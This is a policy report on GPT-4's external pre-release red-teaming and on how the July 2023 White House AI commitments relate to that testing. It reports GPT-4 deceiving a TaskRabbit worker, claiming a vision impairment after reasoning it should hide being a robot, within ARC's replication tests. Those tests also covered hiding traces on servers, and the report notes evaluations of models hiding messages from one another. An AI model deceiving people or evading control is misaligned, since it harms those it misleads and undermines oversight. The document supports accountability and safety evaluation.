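# From GPT-4's External Testing to the Red-Teaming Pledges of 2023

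## What did outsiders test on GPT-4 before its release, and on what terms?

OpenAI, an American company, released its large language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the seven months before the release, it gave early versions to more than 50 outside specialists to find out what harm the model could do. As part of the same effort, it gave access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, which studied whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Four months after the release, OpenAI and six other AI companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test new models for dangers.

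### Models, red teams and system cards

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It gains most of its abilities in pre-training, when its developer trains it on a huge quantity of text. Developers then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on selected examples, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI had people rank competing answers and then trained the model towards the answers they preferred.

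When a model replies that it cannot do something, it may lack the ability, or its training may have taught it to refuse. A tester can find out which directly by fine-tuning the model on that task. Fine-tuning access is permission for an outsider to do this. It matters because, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concedes, fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while the pre-trained model's underlying capabilities remain latent.

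Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws and harmful capabilities in a system by probing it as an adversary would. The term was already common in computer security, where a red team attacks its own organisation's defences. OpenAI used it more loosely to include stress testing and searching for unusual edge cases as well as deliberate attacks. In a footnote, the company said it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances".

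OpenAI described the testing in a system card, a developer's report on a model's risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards added. GPT-4's card is the second half of the model's technical report and does not cover image inputs or custom fine-tuning. The rest of the report gives no details of the model's size, training data or computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving them out.

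External testing is done by people who are not the developer's employees, even if the developer chooses and pays them. In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not control judges the model against a stated standard. GPT-4's testing was external, and it was pre-deployment because it came before the public release. It was not an audit, and OpenAI did not call it one. The company wrote that it was committed to independent auditing and that the system card contained "some initial steps and ideas" in that direction.

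### Why OpenAI wanted outsiders

OpenAI had used outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Four of its staff later explained why in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). They argue that outsiders find risks nobody had listed, get past safeguards the developer thought were sound, and bring knowledge the developer lacks. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a recipe would work, which most machine-learning engineers cannot. Outside testers are most needed for a new kind of model, when no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody has enough experience with the system to design one.

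Their fourth reason is independence, since outside experts strengthen trust in the results by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". This reason is the weakest of the four for GPT-4, because OpenAI picked the testers, paid at least some of them and wrote up the findings. Ahmad and colleagues also point to a subtler conflict, since testers often have research or business interests of their own, and early access can give them a head start on rivals. None of this makes the findings wrong, but it does mean that readers have to take OpenAI's word for a good deal.

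This section describes which outsiders tested GPT-4 before its release, what they tested, which versions they saw, what access they had, who published the results, and who decided on release.

### Who the testers were

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. No outsider in this programme therefore had a say on whether to train the model. OpenAI approached people mainly from these fields:

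- fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), and trust and safety work at technology firms;
- disinformation, cybersecurity, chemistry, and biological and nuclear risks;
- economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction.

The acknowledgements name 41 people, including Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

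The card does not give the testers' terms of employment, so these details come from the press. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts for a six-month test. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) likewise says OpenAI paid White to try to make the system do something bad. Information Age, in *Capability testing of GPT-4 revealed, as EU regulatory pressure persists*, cited the Financial Times as reporting that each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model and that most of those interviewed earned around $100 an hour.

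Fifty people working 10 to 40 hours each would have spent roughly 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or at most about one person's full-time working year, spread over a dozen or more fields. That is enough to find striking failures, but it is little testing for a general-purpose system that would soon have a vast number of users.

OpenAI acknowledged that its group of testers was skewed. It chose people for their prior research or experience in the risk areas, which favoured those with a good deal of higher education or industry experience. Most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought this probably affected how the testers interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model on politics and values. It added that its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks that most concern academics and AI firms.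 OpenAI's staff also designed and tested most of the safeguards in English and from a US point of view.

### What they looked for, and what they found

OpenAI's system card covers twelve areas of risk, from false statements and hateful content to weapons, privacy, cyberattacks and effects on the economy. According to Ahmad and colleagues, outside testing of GPT-4 prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities and power-seeking behaviour.

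Testers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and measured how long the research took. GPT-4 shortened it, in some cases by several hours and without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and make it understandable to a layperson. The testers also found that many answers were too vague to use or contained mistakes that would delay anyone who relied on them, and that long answers were worse in this respect than short ones. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose, a question that chemists and biologists are poorly placed to answer.

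External security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain a vulnerability in code if the code was short enough, but did poorly at writing a working attack. It drafted convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) when the tester supplied background on the target, but struggled to find that background itself.

Other testers worked on everyday misuse. Paul Röttger of Rewire, a tool for detecting toxic content, asked GPT-4 for things like extremist recruitment messages and advice on self-harm. According to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, he told OpenAI when the model complied, and tried again after the company had dealt with the problem. Frase examined whether GPT-4 could help criminals.

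The testers influenced GPT-4 mainly through this back-and-forth. OpenAI trained the model on prompts that red teamers had written, and collected extra data to teach it to refuse requests for dangerous chemical syntheses. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but that figure reflects all of its safety training, so the testers can take only part of the credit. Some findings also led to new tests. According to Ahmad and colleagues, after red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as plain characters, OpenAI built evaluations of whether one model could hide a message in a form that another could read.

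### Which GPT-4 they saw, and how

The card describes two versions of GPT-4: GPT-4-early, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions but had few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch, the safer version released to the public. Outside experts used GPT-4-early and a series of later versions with safeguards still under development, which OpenAI calls precursors to GPT-4-launch. The card mentions adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch itself only as an internal exercise on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

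Giving outsiders unfinished versions made sense because a model with few safeguards shows what the technology can do at its worst, and problems found early can still be fixed. OpenAI left the raw pre-trained model out of the comparison because the domain experts had found it hard to get the behaviour they were looking for from it. The drawback is that, according to the system card, nobody outside the company checked whether the last round of changes had worked or had introduced new problems.

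Most testers could only write prompts and read the answers. One tester, however, connected GPT-4 to outside tools, including a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a chemical catalogue, and got it to propose purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless example, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Prompting GPT-4 alone would not have revealed this, so what testers find depends heavily on which tools they are allowed to connect to a model.

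### ARC's test of autonomous replication

ARC's work was what is now called a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do something that would cause severe harm. ARC tested for autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources and set up copies of itself without human help. Its evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR. The team's 2023 paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues), adds the ability to adapt to new challenges to this definition, and argues that systems with these abilities could have far-reaching consequences that are hard to foresee. METR still does this kind of work, and on 22 September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

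Beth Barnes, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, led the team at ARC. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, she explained why ARC set its danger threshold at the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself, assuming no human tried to stop it. Her reasoning was that most technologies do limited damage when they go wrong because a person has to decide each time to use them, but a system that seeks power and runs without a person in the loop is not limited in this way.

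A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote, returned the results and let it delegate subtasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The testers gave the model individual tasks this would require, watched where it got stuck, then improved its tools and tried again.

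Without fine-tuning access, ARC had to approximate what fine-tuning might have achieved. Sometimes a person chose the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected its false statements to see whether it could continue. ARC also had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as the web browser and followed the model's instructions on where to click.

Even with this help, GPT-4 failed at the overall task. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, and OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. Barnes said the model had extensive knowledge of how such schemes work but was poor at applying it to its situation.

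The human assistance strengthens ARC's finding, because it was meant to overstate what the model could do alone, and a failure under generous conditions is more reassuring than one under strict conditions. But picking good answers and correcting errors by hand only fixes the problems a tester notices, and fine-tuning might have improved the model in ways ARC's team did not anticipate. A bigger weakness is that ARC had several early versions but never the final model, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI itself identified these as improvements on some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions. The evidence for "probably not" therefore came from models weaker, in relevant respects, than the one a reader would take "current" in OpenAI's summary to mean. OpenAI did call the experiments preliminary, and listed further tests that a reliable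 judgement would need.

### Who published, and who decided

OpenAI wrote the system card, chose its examples (which it describes as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular harms) and decided what to redact. ARC posted its own update, which the card cites, in March 2023, and several red teamers gave interviews after the launch.

Outside accounts of the testing sometimes differ from the card's. OpenAI reports that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, but White told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. Both statements can be true, because White had connected the model to outside sources of information, and proposing a compound does not mean working out how to make it. Still, the card, which came from a company with a product to launch, describes the leukaemia drug rather than the nerve agent reported in the newspaper.

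Some testers thought the exercise had not gone far enough. Marketplace reported Aviv Ovadya's criticism two weeks after the release in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023). Frase wanted testing under conditions of real use because, as CSET quotes her, "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She also called for a public ledger of incidents. OpenAI itself described the red teaming as useful for gaining insight into a new and complex model, but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

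OpenAI alone decided whether to release GPT-4. Testers could report a danger, but the company would decide what to do about it. The system card's acknowledgements say that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans. The card does not set out any result that would have stopped the launch, and ARC had no settled rule either. When an interviewer asked Barnes at what point an evaluator would tell a laboratory not to release a model, she answered that her team was still working out how this would operate.

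OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions and asked how different ways of launching GPT-4 might affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of concern about the race, and released the model in March. It regarded the forecasting method as experimental, and the forecasters were asked about competition, not whether the model was safe. Even so, the episode confirms that outside views were advisory. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers.

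| Feature | Expert red team | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | More than 50 specialists chosen by OpenAI, at least some of them paid | ARC's evaluation team, as part of the same programme |
| What they tested | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, disinformation, harmful content and other risks | Autonomous replication and acquisition of resources |
| Versions seen | GPT-4-early and later pre-release versions | Several early versions; not the final model |
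| Access | Prompts, in at least one case with outside tools attached | Prompts inside ARC's own program; no fine-tuning |
| Who published | OpenAI, in the system card; some testers spoke to the press | OpenAI, in the system card; ARC posted its own update |
| Who decided on release | OpenAI | OpenAI |

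## What did the July 2023 White House pledge require, and how much of it matches GPT-4's testing?

On 21 July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to red-team new models with their own staff and outside experts, to give attention to five named areas of risk, and to publish their findings. OpenAI had already done most of this for GPT-4. But the promise applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and the red-teaming clause did not require testing before release.

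### The promises that bear on testing

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* gives the full text of the pledge and groups its eight commitments under safety, security and trust. Four relate to testing: red teaming (commitment 1), sharing information (2), rewarding outsiders who find flaws (4) and public reports (6). The other four are about securing model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), marking AI-generated sound and images, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended all eight to stay in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

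In Commitment 1, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. They also commit, more specifically, to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", drawing on "independent domain experts", for all major public releases of new models in scope.

The companies promised a "regime", meaning a standing arrangement, which is more than the single testing campaign OpenAI had run on GPT-4. But the clause sets no minimum for the number of testers, their hours or their access. A company that hired three chemists for an afternoon could hardly call its testing "detailed", but the clause doesn't specify how much testing would be enough.

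The pledge also does not define "independent". A company could take it to mean "not on our staff", and the GPT-4 testers would then qualify, although OpenAI picked them and paid at least some of them. An Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2023) noted that the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

In designing the regime, the companies promised to give "significant attention" to five areas:

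- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system could make weapons easier to develop, design, acquire or use;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a reminder that the same abilities can serve defenders;
- the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, including any capacity to control physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
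- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination.

The clause required companies to give these areas attention, but it did not tie release decisions to bad results. In the 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed how well the signatories had kept their commitments. They had to write their own scoring criteria because the commitments did not define what counted as doing enough. They reduced the red-teaming clause to three yes-or-no indicators: internal red teaming, external red teaming, and coverage of the risks.

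In the same clause, the companies also pledged to advance safety research, including work on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and on making systems harder to misuse. They also pledged to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in public reports.

Commitment 6 covers a company's test findings, as distinct from its testing procedures. Under it, the companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release in scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the main limitations, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing done to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish, and the text names only the company as the judge of which results those are.

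In commitment 4, the companies acknowledged that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", so they promised to offer prizes, contests or bounties (payments for reporting flaws) for systems covered by the pledge, or to add AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. In commitment 2, they promised to set up or join a forum for shared standards, including for red teaming, where they could exchange information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

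### Setting the pledge beside GPT-4's system card

In the table, a close match means OpenAI had tested or published much the same thing for GPT-4. A loose match means the system card contains something related but narrower, or of a different kind.

| Element of the July 2023 pledge | Counterpart in GPT-4's system card | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red teaming (1) | More than 50 outside experts; internal adversarial tests | Close |
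| Domain experts (1) | Testers recruited for research or work experience in a risk area | Close |
| Independence of those experts (1) | Outsiders, but chosen by OpenAI | Loose |
| A standing regime for each major release (1) | Repeated rounds of testing on one model | Loose |
| Biological, chemical and radiological risk (1) | Tests on these three and on nuclear weapons | Close |
| Cyber capabilities (1) | Tests of vulnerability discovery, exploitation and phishing | Close |
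| Tool use (1) | GPT-4 connected to chemistry tools | Close |
| Control of physical systems (1) | A tester's purchase of a chemical that GPT-4 had helped to find | Loose |
| Self-replication (1) | ARC's test of autonomous replication | Close |
| Bias (1) | Tests for stereotypes and demeaning associations | Close |
| Discrimination (1) | Discussion and usage rules, but little testing | Loose |
| Research on interpretability and robustness (1) | A recommendation that developers do more of it | Loose |
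| Disclosure of red-teaming procedures (1) | Account of recruitment, selection biases and rounds of testing | Close |
| Forum for sharing information with companies and governments (2) | No counterpart | None |
| Bounties or prizes for finding flaws (4) | No counterpart | None |
| Public report with safety evaluations and adversarial-test results (6) | The system card as a whole | Close |

The pledge closely matches GPT-4's testing on weapons. The companies promised to examine how systems might "lower barriers to entry", and the testers' main finding was that GPT-4 did this by shortening research for people without scientific training. The pledge also covers "acquisition", and the testers found that GPT-4 could usefully criticise a user's plan for obtaining materials and supply information about equipment and facilities.

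Oddly, the July text never uses the word "nuclear", even though OpenAI had recruited nuclear specialists and tested for nuclear risk alongside the other three. The phrase "national security concerns" is broad enough to cover nuclear threats, and Wang and colleagues include them in their summary of the clause.

The pledge's wording on cyber risks, "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", resembles a heading in OpenAI's system card, "Vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This is weak evidence of copying, since both terms are standard in computer security. GPT-4's testers also examined phishing and other ways of tricking people, which the pledge does not name.

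Self-replication is a more distinctive item in the pledge. OpenAI said in a footnote that "autonomously replicate" referred to the older idea of self-replication, which it traced back at least to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers in 1988. But ARC had tested much more than copying. Its tasks included a phishing attack on a chosen person, hiding the model's traces on a server, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

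In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

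Of these abilities, the pledge mentions only self-copying. A company could meet this requirement by testing whether a model can install itself on another machine, without testing whether it could pay for the machine, hide there, or persuade a stranger to help.

The chemistry test with the leukaemia drug is a clear precedent for testing tool use, and it went beyond proposing compounds. The tester tried to buy one of the compounds GPT-4 had proposed, and the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address. The package still arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish whether the supplier had recognised a university researcher or made an error. The system card describes no test in which GPT-4 ran a machine, so this purchase is the closest it comes to the "capacity to control physical systems".

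GPT-4's testing matched the pledge's item on society more closely on bias than on discrimination. OpenAI gathered evidence of bias in what the model wrote, reporting, for instance, that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. But it acknowledged that it had concentrated on harms of representation, meaning how a model portrays groups of people, and not on harms of allocation, meaning who gets a job, a loan or a visa. Discrimination in the ordinary sense is mostly a harm of allocation. To address those harms, OpenAI relied largely on its usage policies, which forbade customers to use its models for high-risk government decisions such as policing and asylum.

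The published report is the other main overlap. GPT-4's system card contains most of what commitment 6 calls for, with numbers. On a standard set of text snippets meant to provoke abusive replies, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also published an exploit that still worked on the released version, which is the kind of limitation the commitment covers.

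The stated purposes differ, though. Under commitment 6, the companies are to report adversarial tests done to judge a model's "fitness for deployment". OpenAI had presented GPT-4's red teaming as a way to learn about the model, without setting a standard of fitness.

The card offers little that matches commitments 2 and 4. OpenAI released its testing software, OpenAI Evals, for anyone to use, and said it planned to share technical details with further third parties, but neither amounts to a standing exchange with rivals and governments. Four signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set one up when they launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Amazon and Meta had joined by the time Wang and colleagues wrote. The bounties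 in commitment 4 invite anyone to look for flaws, whereas OpenAI had approached its GPT-4 testers itself.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the companies had agreed to "significant new security testing". Very little of this testing was new for OpenAI, whose July pledge added a promise to repeat it.

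### Testing "before their release"

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces in full the fact sheet that the White House issued on the day of the announcement. According to the fact sheet, the signatories will have their own staff and outsiders, including independent experts, test the security of their systems "before their release".

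The red-teaming clause does not explicitly require testing to finish before release. The companies promise a regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope", and that wording would allow testing to continue after the release date. In the preamble to the July text, however, the White House describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public and counts external testing as part of that duty.

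There are good reasons to read the clause the way the fact sheet does. Commitment 6 refers to testing a model's "fitness for deployment", which makes little sense once the model is on sale. The bounties in commitment 4 are for flaws that remain after red teaming, which implies that the red teaming came earlier. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, also summarised commitment 1 as "pre-deployment AI security testing".

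Still, a company that released a model halfway through its outside testing would have broken the fact sheet's promise but could argue that it had kept the clause in the commitments' text. None of the three indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the clause concerns timing. The commitments' text is also better evidence of what the companies agreed to, because OpenAI republished it in full on its own website and only linked to the fact sheet.

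Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments do not specify whether outside experts will test the model just before deployment or an earlier version that may still change. The fact sheet does not specify this either. GPT-4's testing would therefore meet the commitments on this point, even though its outside testers had only earlier versions.

A smaller difficulty is that the phrase "major public releases of new models" leaves unclear whether a released model counts as new when the company later lets it accept images or lets customers fine-tune it. The clause doesn't settle this even though one of its five areas is tool use, which a company can add to a model at any time.

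### Which models were in scope

The fact sheet refers to the companies' "AI systems" without qualification, but the commitments are much narrower. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images and the like) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Their examples of released models that a new one would have to beat are GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

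The pledge therefore used GPT-4 as a benchmark but did not cover it. This rule is sensible because new dangers are most likely to appear in systems that go beyond anything already in use. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thought it targeted an important category of systems. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he also noted that the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build them.

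But Fist noted that the rule seemed to exclude narrow systems that lack GPT-4's breadth, because a program that excels at one task is not "overall" more powerful. In the same commentary, his colleague Caleb Withers recalled that researchers had repurposed a drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. The rule would presumably not cover a tool like that, even though chemical risk is in the first of the five areas. Fist's explanation was that so many organisations can build narrow systems that getting voluntary promises from all of them would be close to impossible.

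"Current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level and more models pass it as the technology improves. If it refers to the date of each new release, the threshold rises with the industry, and the pledge covers only models more powerful than any already released. A company that released a model a month after the leader's, and slightly weaker, would then have no obligation under the red-teaming clause. The list of named models supports the first reading, and the phrase "current industry frontier" supports the second. Neither reading includes a way to measure power, so two companies could also disagree in good faith about whether a model that writes better code but reasons worse about law is more powerful "overall".

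On 12 September 2023, eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the September round, repeated the phrase "before their release", but the red-teaming clause in the accompanying *Voluntary AI Commitments* again lacked it. The scope rule now covered any model more powerful overall than the "current most advanced model" that the signatory itself had produced.

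Most of the September signatories were not competing to build the most powerful general model, so they might never have released anything covered by the July rule. Measuring each company against its own models meant the promise could apply to them. The September text also softened the promise by requiring companies to attend to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and by requiring their red teaming to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations.

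The September rule usually covers more models than the July rule. The July rule applies to a new model that is more powerful than any released model, while the September rule applies to one that is more powerful than any model its maker has produced, released or not. If a company's best model is already on the market, any new model it makes that meets the July test also meets the September test. But if the company is keeping a stronger model in-house, it could release the most powerful model on the market without having to red-team it under the September rule. The July rule would still cover that model.

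### A model exactly as capable as GPT-4

Suppose that in December 2023 a company releases a text model exactly as capable as GPT-4, and that the release counts as a major public one.

If the company signed in July, a model only as powerful as GPT-4 is out of scope, because the pledge covers only more powerful models. This is true whether the bar stayed at its July level or had risen by December. Fist drew this conclusion three days after the announcement, noting that the commitments did not reach systems "less capable or as capable as" GPT-4. The company might well test the model anyway, but the pledge would not require outside testing or a published report, even though GPT-4's own testers had found problems in most of the areas the pledge lists.

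For a company that signed in September, whether the pledge covers a new model as powerful as GPT-4 depends on what the company had built before. If its best earlier model was weaker than GPT-4, the new model is covered, and the company would need a red-teaming regime with independent experts and a public report. The pledge requires nothing for the new model if the company had already built one as powerful.

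Meta released Llama 2, a model less capable than GPT-4, in the same month as the pledge. If Llama 2 was the best model Meta had produced, a successor exactly as good as GPT-4 would have been outside the scope of the text Meta signed in July but within the scope of the text Cohere signed in September.

### A model the company keeps for itself

The company might train a model far more powerful than GPT-4 and let only its own engineers use it, to write software or to help design the next model. That model would meet both scope rules, at least while it was the company's newest and best, but neither version of the red-teaming clause would require testing it.

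The scope rule determines which models are covered, but the duties to red-team and report apply only if there is a public release. In both versions, the red-teaming regime is for "major public releases", and the reports in commitment 6 are for "new significant model public releases". The fact sheets refer to testing "before their release", which also implies that a release is planned. The opening line of commitment 1 could be read more broadly, because it promises red teaming of "models or systems" without mentioning release. But that line is a heading, and the sentence that spells out what the companies will do limits the duty to releases.

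A model in scope that a company never released would fall under commitment 3, in which the companies promised to protect unreleased weights against theft and insider threats. The company would have to secure the model, but it would not have to red-team it or report on it.

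## Did the pledge's red-teaming clause come from GPT-4's testing?

The clause probably came in part from GPT-4's testing, although nobody who drafted it appears to have said so in public. OpenAI helped negotiate the pledge, and during the same weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited GPT-4's testing to the Senate as an example of how a company should check a model before release. But other sources could account for much of the same wording, and they better explain some parts of the clause.

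The close matches between the clause and GPT-4's system card cannot settle the matter, because two texts can match without either author copying the other. The evidence for descent comes in three grades:

- documented influence, where a drafter, or a document from the drafting, names GPT-4's testing as a source;
- shared authorship, where OpenAI publicly argued for an idea on the strength of its own testing while it was negotiating the pledge, and the idea appears in the text;
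- mere resemblance, where the clause matches GPT-4's testing and nothing else connects them.

### The White House meeting of 4 May

Seven weeks after GPT-4's release, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. McCabe reported in the New York Times article *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI* that they talked for more than an hour. Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which also signed the pledge in July, did not attend, so OpenAI was in the conversation earlier than three of the other six signatories.

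In its summary of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed three subjects of discussion: openness about AI systems, the ability to "evaluate, verify, and validate" their safety, and protection against attackers. All three reappear in the July pledge, but they are general enough to fit almost any AI policy. Officials also asked the companies to act in line with two existing government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The summary does not mention red teaming, outside testers or GPT-4.

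President Biden told the executives that they had a fundamental responsibility to make sure their products were safe and secure before release. The pledge's preamble clearly draws on this statement, giving companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before introducing them to the public. The general principle of checking products before release therefore has a source in the government's own statements, but it doesn't specify how the companies were to check them.

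### What Altman told the Senate

Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. His prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), contains the closest public forerunner of the pledge's promises on testing. He wrote that AI companies should meet safety requirements "including internal and external testing prior to release and publication of evaluation results". This is a fair summary of what the companies promised nine weeks later in commitments 1 and 6, except that the pledge used "red-teaming" instead of "testing".

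He used GPT-4 as his example. OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving the model, he wrote, and had outside safety experts red-team it, including on weapons and disinformation. It had also given outside security researchers early access and "facilitated a preliminary model evaluation" by ARC. In the same statement he mentioned the White House meeting and looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps". So in mid-May, while OpenAI was telling legislators about GPT-4's testing, it was also expecting some sort of joint announcement.

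The spoken exchanges went further. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would adopt if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed:

- a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away;
- safety standards built on dangerous capability evaluations, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment;
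- independent audits by experts other than the company or the agency, who could judge whether a model met the standards.

He said, for example, that OpenAI had tested whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of the company's control.

The July pledge includes only part of this. It lists self-replication as an area for attention but omits licensing, which is unsurprising, since a company can't license itself. The companies could have promised pass marks and independent audits without any new law, but they didn't. If Altman's testimony was a source for the clause, the negotiators used his account of what OpenAI had already done and left out most of what he said should come next.

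Altman also overstated what OpenAI had done. In his spoken opening, he told senators that before releasing any new system the company engages outside experts "for detailed reviews and independent audits". In the written version, it engages them "for feedback". Feedback is the better description of GPT-4's testing, because an audit normally needs a standard set beforehand and the testing had no outside standard. When Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy, Altman replied that the months of work on GPT-4 had included deciding what the standards were going to be.

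Others at the hearing joined Altman in asking for outside testing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said in his opening remarks that companies should be required to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He added that the industry needn't wait for Congress, and hoped it would act voluntarily. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in a safety evaluation resembling a clinical trial. He asked for a review like those of the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products.

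A senator and an academic already supported outside testing, drawing on the examples of medicine and social media, and the idea would probably have reached the White House without GPT-4. OpenAI could add a worked example, since it had recruited specialists and published a document describing what they found.

### OpenAI's written submissions in June

In April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for views on holding AI developers accountable. In its reply of 12 June, *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI saw a role for itself and others in making voluntary commitments on "pre-deployment testing, content provenance, and trust and safety". The July pledge covers all three.

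OpenAI seems to be proposing the pledge here, 39 days before it appeared. But it could equally be describing a deal already under discussion, because the talks with the White House had been going on for more than a month. The comment doesn't establish which side thought of the idea. This part of the clause is graded as shared authorship mainly because the comment shows that OpenAI publicly favoured voluntary promises on testing while the two sides were working out the text.

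In the comment, OpenAI also said that it red-teams models with its own staff and with "people who operate independently of the team that builds the system being tested". In this sense, testers can be independent of the engineers even if the company selects them, as OpenAI had selected its GPT-4 testers. The clause's phrase "independent domain experts" fits this meaning, but it fits a stricter one just as well, so the match is suggestive at most.

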